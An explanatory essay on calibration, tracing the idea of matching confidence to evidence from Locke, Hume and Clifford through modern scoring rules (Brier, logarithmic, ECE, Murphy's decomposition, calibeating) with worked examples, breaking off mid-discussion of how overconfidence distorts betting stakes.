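# Calibration as a part of intelligence: confidence, evidence and reliability

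## What it means to match confidence to evidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a reasoner is and how often that reasoner is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80 percent of the days she gives an 80 percent chance of rain. Psychologists measure calibration in people, and computer scientists now measure it in language models, the programs behind chatbots. The measurements rest on an older philosophical idea, that a person should believe a claim only as strongly as the evidence supports it. Many people regard this habit as part of intelligence and expect reasoners who lack it to be less reliable.

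Suppose Martin and Ruth take the same true-or-false quiz of 100 questions and give identical answers, 72 of them right. After each answer they say how sure they are. Martin says "certain" every time. Ruth says "certain" after 20 answers, "fairly sure" after 40 and "a guess" after the other 40. When the examiner asks her for numbers, she says these mean 100, 80 and 50 percent.

| | Confidence | Answers | Right | Hit rate |
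|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 100% | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| Ruth | 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Ruth | 80% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Ruth | 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Judging by their answers, Ruth knows no more than Martin about the subject of the quiz, but she can tell which of her answers are more likely to be right. If the examiner lets each of them look up 40 answers before handing in, Ruth will look up her guesses and find 20 of her 28 mistakes. Martin has no reason to check one answer rather than another, so he would pick 40 at random and find about 11 of his.

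Ruth's confidence matches her hit rates, which is called calibration, and it is higher for her right answers than for her wrong ones, which is called discrimination. A person who gave the same 100 answers and said "72 percent" after every one would also be calibrated, but would have no idea which answers were wrong.

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence, and put it on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who strongly believes they are alive, is fairly confident they will stay alive until their next conference talk, and is less confident the talk will go well. Claims that are true by definition have a credence of 1, and *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, a chapter in an open textbook from Rebus Community, gives the example "All bachelors are unmarried".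 The chapter also connects credences to simply believing a claim or not, through the Lockean thesis, which says that believing a claim is reasonable when one's reasonable credence in it is above some threshold.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists candidates including sense data, known propositions, a person's current mental states and, on one prominent view, whatever beliefs the person is certain of. Most questions about calibration need only the ordinary meaning of evidence, which is the information a reasoner has that bears on whether a claim is true.

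A reasoner is calibrated if, for every credence *p* it uses, the share of claims held at *p* that are true equals *p*. It is overconfident where that share falls below *p*, as Martin's does by 28 points, and underconfident where the share rises above it. The definition applies to collections of claims, because a single claim held at 0.8 will turn out either true or false, and neither result shows that 0.8 was the wrong number.

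### Locke, Hume and Clifford

John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that the grounds for a claim should determine how firmly a person accepts it. He thought certain knowledge covers very little of what people have to decide, so they must rely on probability for the rest. He described degrees of acceptance, or "assent", running from full assurance down through conjecture and doubt to distrust. The right degree depends on how well the claim fits with experience and on the testimony of others. In weighing testimony, a person should consider how many witnesses there are, how honest and skilled they are, what they want, and whether anyone contradicts them.

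Two people can rightly have different confidence in the same claim if they have different evidence. Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes froze so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. A Dutchman would have accepted this at once. The king, who had only the ambassador's word, replied that he had believed the earlier stories but was now sure the man was lying.

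In a later chapter, Locke addressed religious believers who took the strength of their conviction as a sign of divine inspiration. His test for loving the truth was whether a person holds any claim with more assurance than its proofs warrant. Any "surplusage of assurance" must come from a motive other than love of the truth. He also denied that feeling certain is a kind of proof, since "crooked things may be as stiff and inflexible as straight". Zealots on opposite sides cannot all be right, even though they are equally sure.

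David Hume wrote in *Of Miracles* (1748) that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", which is the best-known statement of the principle. For Hume, the evidence was a tally of past experience. He wrote that someone in Britain who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well but may still be disappointed. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other support only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one support fairly strong confidence. In Hume's version of the ice story, an Indian prince refuses to believe the first reports of frost. Hume judged that the prince "reasoned justly", although the reports were true. In a more careful note, he added that people in Sumatra cannot reasonably be certain what water does in a Russian winter, because they have never seen one.

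The Victorian mathematician William Clifford considered it a duty to match belief to evidence. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he describes a shipowner who has reason to think his old ship is unsound. The owner talks himself out of his doubts, sincerely comes to believe the ship is safe, sends it out full of emigrants and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of their deaths because he "had no right to believe" on the evidence he had. Clifford's general rule was that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this a moralized version of evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats evidentialism as the commonsense view of justification and traces it through Hume to Bertrand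 Russell. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1946), Russell advised readers, in nearly modern terms, to give any hypothesis worth considering the degree of credence that the evidence warrants.

Clifford's rule is mainly about whether to believe something at all, whereas Locke and Hume were concerned with how strongly to believe it. Clifford allowed that people must often act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak to justify belief, partly because acting is how they get more evidence. His rule gives no figure for how much evidence is enough.

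None of these writers had a way to measure whether anyone followed the advice. Locke thought it impossible to reduce the degrees of assent to precise rules, because testimony and circumstances vary too much. Hume came closer by using numbers, but he subtracted the smaller tally from the larger and treated the remainder as the force of the evidence, which does not produce a credence. A hundred cases against 50 leave a remainder of 50, and so do 1,050 against 1,000, though the event happened two times in three in the first example and barely more than half the time in the second. Even with a better formula, Hume would have needed to collect many expectations of the same strength and count how many came true, which he never did. That requires people to state their confidence in many claims as numbers, someone to record the outcomes, and a scoring rule that does not reward bluffing.

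### Being right, being justified and being calibrated

Discussions of matching confidence to evidence tend to confuse three properties. A belief is right if it is true, and justified if the believer's evidence supports it. Calibration is a property of a whole set of credences, and depends on how they compare with what turns out to be true. Each of these properties can occur without the other two.

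Clifford also considered a version of his story in which the ship is sound and makes the voyage safely, and he judged the owner just as guilty. Suppose this owner feels equally certain about every old ship he sends out, and one in ten of them sinks. On the safe voyage his belief is true, but he has no good grounds for it, and his record of certainties is poor. Locke described such people as "in the right but by chance".

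For justification alone, imagine a nurse with a new thermometer from a good maker. It has passed its inspection, and nobody on the ward could know that it developed a fault overnight and now reads two degrees low. She takes thirty temperatures, is 95 percent confident in each, and gets all thirty wrong. Her evidence supported every one of those beliefs. (Philosophers disagree about whether justified beliefs could go on missing like this over a long run.)

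The remaining case is a lazy forecaster in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days. He announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning without looking at the satellite pictures, and over the years his record is perfectly calibrated. One morning the pictures show a storm an hour away. He still announces 30 percent and tells a neighbor that it will probably stay dry, and then it pours. He was wrong, and the pictures plainly justified a higher number.

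The cases of the nurse and the forecaster make it hard to treat calibration as simply the measurable version of Hume's principle. Hume's principle concerns how a person uses evidence, while calibration depends only on how well confidence matches outcomes, however the person arrived at that confidence. A good record is some sign that a person has been using evidence well, and a bad record is some sign that they haven't, but either inference can fail. Separate terms for the two criticisms are therefore useful. "Overconfidence" means only that confidence was higher than the measured rate of being right, which is true of the nurse. "Irrational overconfidence" means that confidence was unreasonable given the evidence, which is true of the shipowner but not of the nurse.

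### Three forms of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy sorted the research literature and found that psychologists had used "overconfidence" to mean three different things.

Overestimation is thinking one has done better than one has. Moore and Healy give the example of a student who believes he got five questions right on a ten-question quiz when he got three. The term also covers overestimating one's ability, control over events or chance of success. About 64 percent of the empirical studies Moore and Healy found examined overestimation.

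Overplacement is overestimating how well one compares with other people, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Only about 5 percent of the overconfidence studies examined it, though a separate literature covers the "better-than-average" effect.

Overprecision, which is being too sure that one knows the truth, accounted for the remaining 31 percent. Researchers usually test for it by asking for a numerical range, such as one that the respondent is 90 percent sure contains the length of the Nile. If far fewer than 90 percent of such ranges contain the true figure, they are too narrow. People can also be overprecise about an unflattering belief. In another of Moore and Healy's examples, 100 students are all at least 90 percent sure that they scored below five out of ten on a quiz. As a group they are too sure, because 20 of them scored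 above five.

The distinction matters because people can be overconfident in one form and underconfident in another. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but also mistakenly believe they did worse than others. Someone who reads only that "people are overconfident on hard tasks" would wrongly conclude that people also think they did better than others.

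In the most common kind of experiment, however, two of the forms coincide. The researcher asks a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then asks how likely the respondent's answer is to be right. A person who is too sure of their answer is overestimating their performance on that item, and is also too certain about what absinthe is. The same is true of Martin's quiz. He said he was certain of all 100 answers, which implies a score of 100, but he got 72. Each time, he also expressed more certainty about a fact than his record supports. We can't tell whether he overplaces himself without asking how he thinks he did compared with the other candidates. Even if he believes he beat most of them, he might be correct.

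### Two claims about calibration and intelligence

Most people would probably call Ruth a better reasoner than Martin, even though their answers are the same. That judgment could rest on either of two claims, which need different kinds of support.

The predictive claim is that reasoners who track their own uncertainty are more reliable than those who do not. One could test this by measuring many people's calibration on one set of questions and checking whether the better calibrated make fewer or less serious mistakes on other tasks. Locke made an early, informal version of the claim when he observed, without counting cases, that the people who have examined their opinions least are generally the fiercest in holding them.

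The predictive claim is true by definition unless "reliable" means something other than "calibrated". It could mean getting more answers right, in which case Ruth and Martin tie. It could also mean being safer to rely on. If a listener acts only on answers marked "certain", all 20 of Ruth's will be right, but 28 of Martin's 100 will be wrong. Evidence that calibrated people are safer to rely on does not show that they know more.

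According to the constitutive claim, tracking one's uncertainty is part of intelligence. A correlation alone cannot establish this. Tall people tend to do better at basketball, but height is not part of skill at the game. Knowing when to fold is part of playing poker well, even on a night when the most reckless player wins the money. Whether calibration is more like height or knowing when to fold depends on how intelligence is defined. If it is the ability to produce right answers, Martin is as intelligent as Ruth, as far as this quiz can show, and her calibration is a separate virtue, something like honesty. If it includes handling the limits of one's own knowledge, she is ahead of him regardless of what happens to the people who take their advice.

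## How calibration is measured

Several formulas can be used to score a record of stated credences and outcomes, and they can rank the same people differently. The differences are easiest to see when each formula is applied to the same example.

Suppose three people each state a credence in the same 100 claims, 50 of which are true. A says 0.5 for every claim. B says 0.8 for 50 claims, 40 of which are true, and 0.2 for the other 50, 10 of which are true. C sorts the claims into the same two groups as B, but says 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

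| | Credence | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

### The calibration curve

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote a definition by the statistician Philip Dawid, which groups the days on which a forecaster gave roughly the same chance of rain and compares that forecast with how often it rained. Plotting the frequency of rain against the forecast for every forecast value gives the calibration curve. The forecaster is calibrated if the curve follows the diagonal.

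A's curve is a single point on the diagonal, and B's is two points on it. Both of C's points lie off the diagonal, because only 80 percent of the claims C called certain were true, and 20 percent of the claims C ruled out were true. Overconfidence usually produces a curve flatter than the diagonal, like C's.

An early example comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 7 percent of the forecasts below 20 percent, but after only half of the forecasts of 80 percent or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but needed to adjust the stated probabilities. He added that judging how useful forecasts are requires knowing how often the forecaster uses each probability, as well as how closely the forecasts match the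 observed frequencies.

### Mean confidence minus accuracy

The simplest single number is the difference between how sure people are on average and how often they are right:

overconfidence = mean confidence − share of answers right

One measure of calibration is average confidence minus the percentage of answers that are right. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for 11 language models. They were 88 percent confident on average and right 79 percent of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

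C's credences average 0.5 and half the claims are true, so the formula gives a difference of zero, as it does for A and B. C's credences are too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom, and these errors cancel. To avoid this, researchers use confidence in answers instead of credence in claims. A credence of 0.2 that a claim is true becomes a confidence of 0.8 that it is false. B then gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right, a gap of zero. C gives 100 answers at a confidence of 1 and also gets 80 right, a gap of 0.2.

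Even then, a person's overconfidence on hard questions may cancel out their underconfidence on easy ones, leaving a gap of zero over the whole test.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents this. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the size of the gap in each group while ignoring its sign, and averages the gaps, so that larger groups count for more:

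ECE = Σ (*nₖ* / *N*) × |share rightₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

Here *N* is the number of answers and *nₖ* is the number in group *k*. The formula works equally well for credences in claims. A and B both have an ECE of 0. C is off by 0.2 in each group, so C's ECE is 0.2.

ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore report the signed gap next to it. A more serious problem arises when ECE is used to choose between reasoners, since A and B get the same score although B knows much more. If an examiner paid people according to their ECE, B would have no reason to offer any opinions, because answering 0.5 to every question would earn just as much.

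### The Brier score

Brier worried about this kind of behavior. Forecasters could often do better by studying the scoring system than by studying the weather, and he wanted a score that would not tempt them to forecast anything other than what they thought would happen. His solution, in the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, is:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the credence, and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as today's.)

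A loses 0.25 on every claim, so A scores 0.25. B is on the right side of 80 claims, losing 0.04 on each, and on the wrong side of 20, losing 0.64 on each, so B scores 0.16. C loses nothing on 80 claims and 1 point on each of the other 20, so C scores 0.20.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people expect their best score when they state their real credence. Suppose B's real credence in a claim is *q* and B says *p*. There is a chance of *q*, as B sees it, that the claim is true and costs (1 − *p*)², and a chance of 1 − *q* that it is false and costs *p*². So B expects to lose:

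*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

B's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero if *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so B minimizes the expected loss only by reporting its real credence. If that credence is 0.8, B expects to lose 0.16 by saying 0.8 and 0.20 by rounding up to 1. These match the scores that B and C receive.

Squaring the distance between *p* and *y* is essential. If the examiner used the plain distance instead, B's expected penalty would be 0.32 for saying 0.8 and only 0.20 for saying 1, so B would do better by faking certainty. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn against the linear score, a closely related rule that people find appealing but that is not proper.

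*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with first stating the general idea clearly, in 1956. McCarthy is better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

### The logarithmic score

The other common proper rule dates from a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. It depends on the probability a person gave to whatever turned out to be the case:

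logarithmic score = average of −ln *p* for true claims and −ln(1 − *p*) for false ones

Someone who has a credence of *q* and states a probability of *p* expects to lose −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope of this loss with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is smallest at *p* = *q*.

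A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.50. C's score is infinite because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single false claim held at 1 would have been enough to make it infinite, and C has ten, along with ten true claims held at 0.

Even if C had been slightly more cautious and said 0.99 and 0.01, C's logarithmic score would be 0.93, still worse than A's, while C's Brier score would be just under 0.20, still better than A's. Both rules are proper and both rank B first, but the logarithmic score puts A second and the Brier score puts C second. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

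Following work by the statistician Mark Schervish, Gneiting and Raftery explain the disagreement between scores in terms of the decisions people base on forecasts. People act at different probability thresholds. One person takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 30 percent, and another grounds an aircraft when the chance of a fault is above 0.1 percent. A proper score is in effect an average of the losses these people incur by relying on the forecasts. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where the difference between 99 percent and 99.99 percent matters a lot.

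The better rule therefore depends on what the forecasts are for. The paper *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* defends the infinite penalty as an advantage, and it may well be one for the aircraft. On an ordinary quiz it is awkward, because everyone who has been certain and wrong even once gets the same score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that forecasting sites differ, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus using the logarithmic score.

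### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score mixes how much a person knows with how well they label it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the two. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Let *ō* be the share of all claims that are true, and *oₖ* the share that are true among the *nₖ* claims to which a person gave the credence *pₖ*. Then:

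uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

resolution = Σ (*nₖ* / *N*) × (*oₖ* − *ō*)²

calibration error = Σ (*nₖ* / *N*) × (*oₖ* − *pₖ*)²

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Resolution is higher the more the piles differ from the overall average, so it reflects how well a person has sorted the claims. Calibration error is the squared distance between the label on each pile and the share of it that is true. (Murphy's own name for this last term is "reliability", which is confusing, since a forecaster wants it to be low.)

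| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Siegert also found a much shorter derivation, which A, B and C illustrate. It compares three sets of forecasts: the original ones (C's), the same forecasts with each pile relabelled with the share of it that was true (B's), and a constant forecast of the overall average (A's). Uncertainty is A's score, 0.25. Resolution is the improvement from A to B, 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Calibration error is how much worse C scores than B, 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04.

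C scores worse than B only because of overconfidence. They sorted the claims identically, so the whole difference of 0.04 comes from the labels. C still scores better than A, who is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular claim, because C's sorting improves the score by 0.09 and the overconfident labels worsen it by only 0.04.

That margin can vanish. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error. For someone who only ever says 1 or 0, the Brier score is the share of claims they get wrong, so C has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to beat A. If each of C's piles had been 70 percent right instead of 80, C would have scored 0.30, which is worse than someone who had not read the questions. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he tries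 to beat the system by stating only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it.

The decomposition also shows that a low Brier score requires knowledge as well as decent calibration, so the score should not be called a measure of calibration, as it often is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 language models by Brier score and described the lowest scorers as the best calibrated. Yet its own baseline, a reasoner who guesses at random among four options and always says "25 percent", is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875, far worse than the best models, which scored 0.103.

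### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination, or how well credences separate true claims from false ones, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve shows the share of true claims and the share of false claims that received credences above a given cutoff. Moving the cutoff from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the curve.

The area is the chance that the person gave a randomly drawn true claim a higher credence than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting as half. For B, the true claim is in the 0.8 pile with probability 0.8 and the false claim is in the 0.2 pile with probability 0.8, so B orders the pair correctly 64 percent of the time. In another 32 percent of cases both claims come from the same pile, and half of these count, so B's area is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. C's area is also 0.80, because only the order of the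 credences matters. For A, every pair is a tie, so the area is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

A forecaster can discriminate perfectly between outcomes and still be poorly calibrated. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes one who gives a 75 percent chance of rain on every day that turns out rainy and a 25 percent chance on every day that turns out dry. The area under this forecaster's ROC curve is 1, the highest possible, but both forecasts are off by 25 percentage points, since it rains on all of the 75 percent days and none of the 25 percent days.

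Resolution and the ROC area usually rise and fall together, but *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction. Someone who said 0.2 wherever B said 0.8, and vice versa, would have B's resolution of 0.09 but an area of 0.2. Their Brier score would be a poor 0.52, because their calibration error would be 0.36.

B's area of 0.80 is for separating true claims from false ones. Psychologists who study metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking, usually want to know whether confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. B does no better than chance at this, because all 100 of B's judgments, counted as answers, have the same confidence of 0.8, including the 20 that are wrong. Ruth, whose quiz answers ranged from "certain" to "a guess", has an area of about 0.76 on this measure, and Martin, who was certain of everything,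 has 0.5.

Comparing people this way is difficult because how well confidence tracks right answers depends partly on how good the person is at the task. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. Ordinary d′ measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, in standard deviations. For B, who accepts 80 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, it is about 1.7. Hu, Yang and Luo (2022), in *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings*, explain that meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the confidence ratings a person actually gave, assuming no noise was added between answering and rating. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 when a person's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers, and for B it is 0.

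The ratio does not measure calibration. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, people rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 does not correspond to any particular hit rate. It is also unclear whether the ratio is a fixed trait of a person. Hu and colleagues found that it depended so much on what a task required that a person's results on two tasks of the same general kind could be almost unrelated.

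### Groups, samples and question formats

All of these measures can mislead when the data are thin or badly grouped. For example, a person might give 50 answers at 72 percent confidence and get 45 right, then give 50 at 78 percent and get 30 right. If an examiner puts all the answers between 70 and 80 percent in one group, the mean confidence and the hit rate are both 75 percent, and the ECE is zero. If the examiner splits that group at 75 percent, confidence and hit rate differ by 18 points in each half, and the ECE is 0.18.

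Very small groups cause the opposite error. If B had given each answer a slightly different number close to 0.8, and the examiner had made a separate group for each number, every group would hold one answer, either right or wrong. The ECE would then be about 0.32 even though B is calibrated.

No grouping is correct in general. Michael and colleagues used ten equal ranges and an eleventh group for answers given with complete certainty. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten groups, warned that the results depend on that choice, and added a smoothed version without boundaries. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes another remedy, CORP, in which an algorithm picks the groups instead of the researcher. Grouping also affects Murphy's decomposition. Siegert explains that when researchers replace forecasts with group averages, the three terms add up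 to the Brier score of those averages, which may differ from the score of the original forecasts.

A more common problem is that small samples make calibration hard to judge. If someone gives 20 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 16 right, the hit rate of 80 percent is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated person would get 16 or fewer right about 13 percent of the time by luck. The same hit rate over 200 answers is much stronger evidence, since a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly less than once in ten thousand tries. A calibration curve with ten groups needs hundreds of answers before its bends are good evidence of miscalibration.

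Luck also distorts estimates of how much better labels could improve a person's score. If an examiner relabels each pile with its hit rate in one small sample, the new labels will fit chance results in that sample. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the decomposition therefore gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that relabeling could achieve.

Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. B's 0.16 is good when half the claims are true, but if only 5 percent were true, a person could score 0.0475 by giving every claim a probability of 0.05. Meteorologists often adjust for this with a skill score, the share of the reference forecaster's loss that a person avoids. With A as the reference, B's skill is 0.36 and C's is 0.20. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally not proper. However, Murphy showed that for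 the Brier skill score, the gain from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

Measuring calibration also requires a rule for skipped questions. When a language model refused to answer, ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted the refusal as a random guess at 25 percent. Dropping the question would have made the models that refused most often on hard questions look better than they were.

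The format of the question can change the result. The same people can look fairly well calibrated when they state their confidence as a percentage, but badly overconfident when they give ranges they are 90 percent sure contain the answer, which is the usual test of overprecision. It would be a mistake to treat results from the two formats as measurements of the same quantity.

Ranges are also easy to game if the examiner only counts hits. A respondent can give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one, and be right exactly 90 percent of the time. Gneiting and Raftery recommend an interval score that also counts width. For a 90 percent range, the loss is the width of the range, plus 20 times the distance from the range to the true figure if that figure falls outside it.

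Michael and colleagues asked language models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and then to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability for each guess, so the researchers could check each stated probability on its own, without collecting a group of similar answers.

### Calibration without knowledge

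Forecaster A got perfect calibration by stating the overall average, but a forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing the average. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose any sequence of wet and dry days.

Suppose an adversary controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 points. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can stay well calibrated. Suppose he tosses a coin to decide between 49 and 51 percent. The adversary doesn't know how the coin will land, so she can't send rain only on the 49 percent days. If she sends rain on nearly all the days when he tosses the coin, he sees this in his records and moves to higher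 numbers. Foster and Vohra proved that some method of this kind brings stated probabilities and actual frequencies as close together as one likes, whatever the weather.

Foster and Vohra later gave a short proof. Let the forecaster's loss be his calibration error over a long run of days, and allow him to announce only multiples of 1/*k*. Suppose he knows the odds with which Nature, his opponent, will choose each possible sequence of weather. He can then work out the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and announce the nearest multiple, which keeps his expected calibration error below 1/*k*. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who can hold his expected losses to some level when he knows his opponent's odds can also do so without knowing them, if he can randomize. So a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather also has a random strategy that keeps his expected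 calibration error below 1/*k*.

Stricter checks can expose some ignorant forecasters. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, a constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days taken separately, but it fails badly on days that follow two dry ones, since those are always wet. However, Foster and Vohra report that a random method can pass every check that a computer could carry out. They also describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of days. If such a test almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can almost always pass it too, even if the test is kept secret.

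These methods need a long series of forecasts, with the outcome known after each one, so nobody could use them on a single quiz. But the results do undermine any inference from calibration to knowledge. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) says that calibration alone cannot separate true expertise from uninformative procedures. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by their Brier score instead. On their account, expertise lies in sorting similar cases together, which clever labeling cannot replace. For example, a forecaster who has noticed that rain nearly always lasts exactly two days can use that pattern to group similar days.

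This leaves people like C, who have real knowledge but attach the wrong probabilities to it. Once the results are known, those probabilities are easy to correct by replacing C's 1s with 0.8 and C's 0s with 0.2. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always improve calibration but cannot improve resolution. C's listeners, however, need a correction they can apply before the results are known.

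Foster and Hart showed how to do this, and called it "calibeating". Suppose C's claims come up one at a time, and everyone learns the answer before the next. Whenever C says 1, a bystander who knows nothing about the subject announces how often the claims C previously gave a 1 turned out to be true, and does the same for C's 0s. Over a long enough run, the bystander's Brier score is no worse than C's would be without the calibration error (0.16 instead of 0.20). Foster and Hart proved that this works for any series of outcomes and forecasts, even one designed to defeat it. The bystander can't improve on A's score this way, because A has no calibration error to remove.

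The bystander's forecasts need not be calibrated, but Foster and Hart also give a more elaborate method, again using randomness, whose forecasts calibeat and are also calibrated. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines how much these results depend on squaring the errors. A forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier measure is also calibrated by every other proper rule whose penalties have an upper limit, which excludes the logarithmic score. Calibeating is less robust, since Foster and Hart constructed a case in which one forecaster calibeats another under the Brier score but not under a different proper rule.

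They also proved that forecasts are calibrated exactly when people who take them at face value could not have done better, in the long run, with any other fixed response to a given number. For instance, someone who insures against B's 0.8 claims being false will pay up to 20 percent of the possible loss, which is what the cover is worth. Someone who trusts C's 1s will buy no insurance and will bear the full loss on the one claim in five that is false.

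## Why misplaced confidence makes a reasoner less reliable

The person most likely to trust C's certainties is C. People act on their own confidence all the time, usually without stating it to anyone. This suggests an argument that overconfidence makes reasoners less reliable, even if it takes nothing away from what they know:

1. Reasoners use their confidence to decide whether to answer, how much to stake, when to stop checking and how far to heed other people.
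2. If their confidence is too high, they answer when they should abstain, stake too much, stop checking too early and heed others too little.
3. These errors lead to more mistakes, or more expensive ones, for the reasoners and for anyone who depends on them.
4. Therefore two reasoners with the same knowledge can differ in how safe they are to rely on.

The first premise is a claim about behavior, which psychologists have tested. The second is mostly arithmetic, and the third depends on how much harm mistakes do.

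### Deciding whether to answer

Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 3 for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. A candidate who has a chance *p* of being right can expect this many points from answering:

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

The result is positive only if *p* is above 0.75, so candidates should leave a question blank unless they are more than 75 percent sure.

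Nora, Victor and Iris know the same things. Each would get 90 percent of 50 easy questions and 60 percent of 50 hard ones right. Nora is calibrated, so she is 90 percent sure of each easy answer and 60 percent sure of each hard one. Victor is 95 percent sure of every answer, and Iris is 60 percent sure of every answer.

| | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
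| Nora | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 30 |
| Victor | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75% | 0 |
| Iris | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Victor expects to score 80. He earns the same 30 points as Nora on the easy questions, then loses them all on the hard ones. Iris makes no mistakes, but she gives up the 30 points she could have earned, so she loses as much through underconfidence as Victor does through overconfidence.

Errors in confidence matter here only if they put someone on the wrong side of the threshold. If Victor were 99 percent sure of the easy answers and 70 percent sure of the hard ones, he would be overconfident about both and still score 30. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 1 point, the threshold would be 50 percent, and all three candidates would answer everything and score 50. With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold would be 90 percent, and Victor would still answer everything and score −150.

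Nora needed both calibration and the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones to earn her points. A candidate who was 75 percent sure of every answer, and right 75 percent of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but her expected score would be zero whether she answered or not.

### Stakes, checking and advice

Overconfidence can do more damage when people choose how much to risk. Suppose Nora and Victor each have $1,000 and bet on their hard answers at even odds. Both use the Kelly rule, which makes money grow fastest over a long series of such bets. It tells gamblers to stake a share 2*p* − 1 of their remaining money, where *p* is the chance of winning. Nora puts her chance of being right at 60 percent, so she stakes 20 percent each time. Victor puts his at 95 percent, so he stakes 90 percent. After ten bets with six wins and four losses, Nora has about $1,220 and Victor has less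 than $5.

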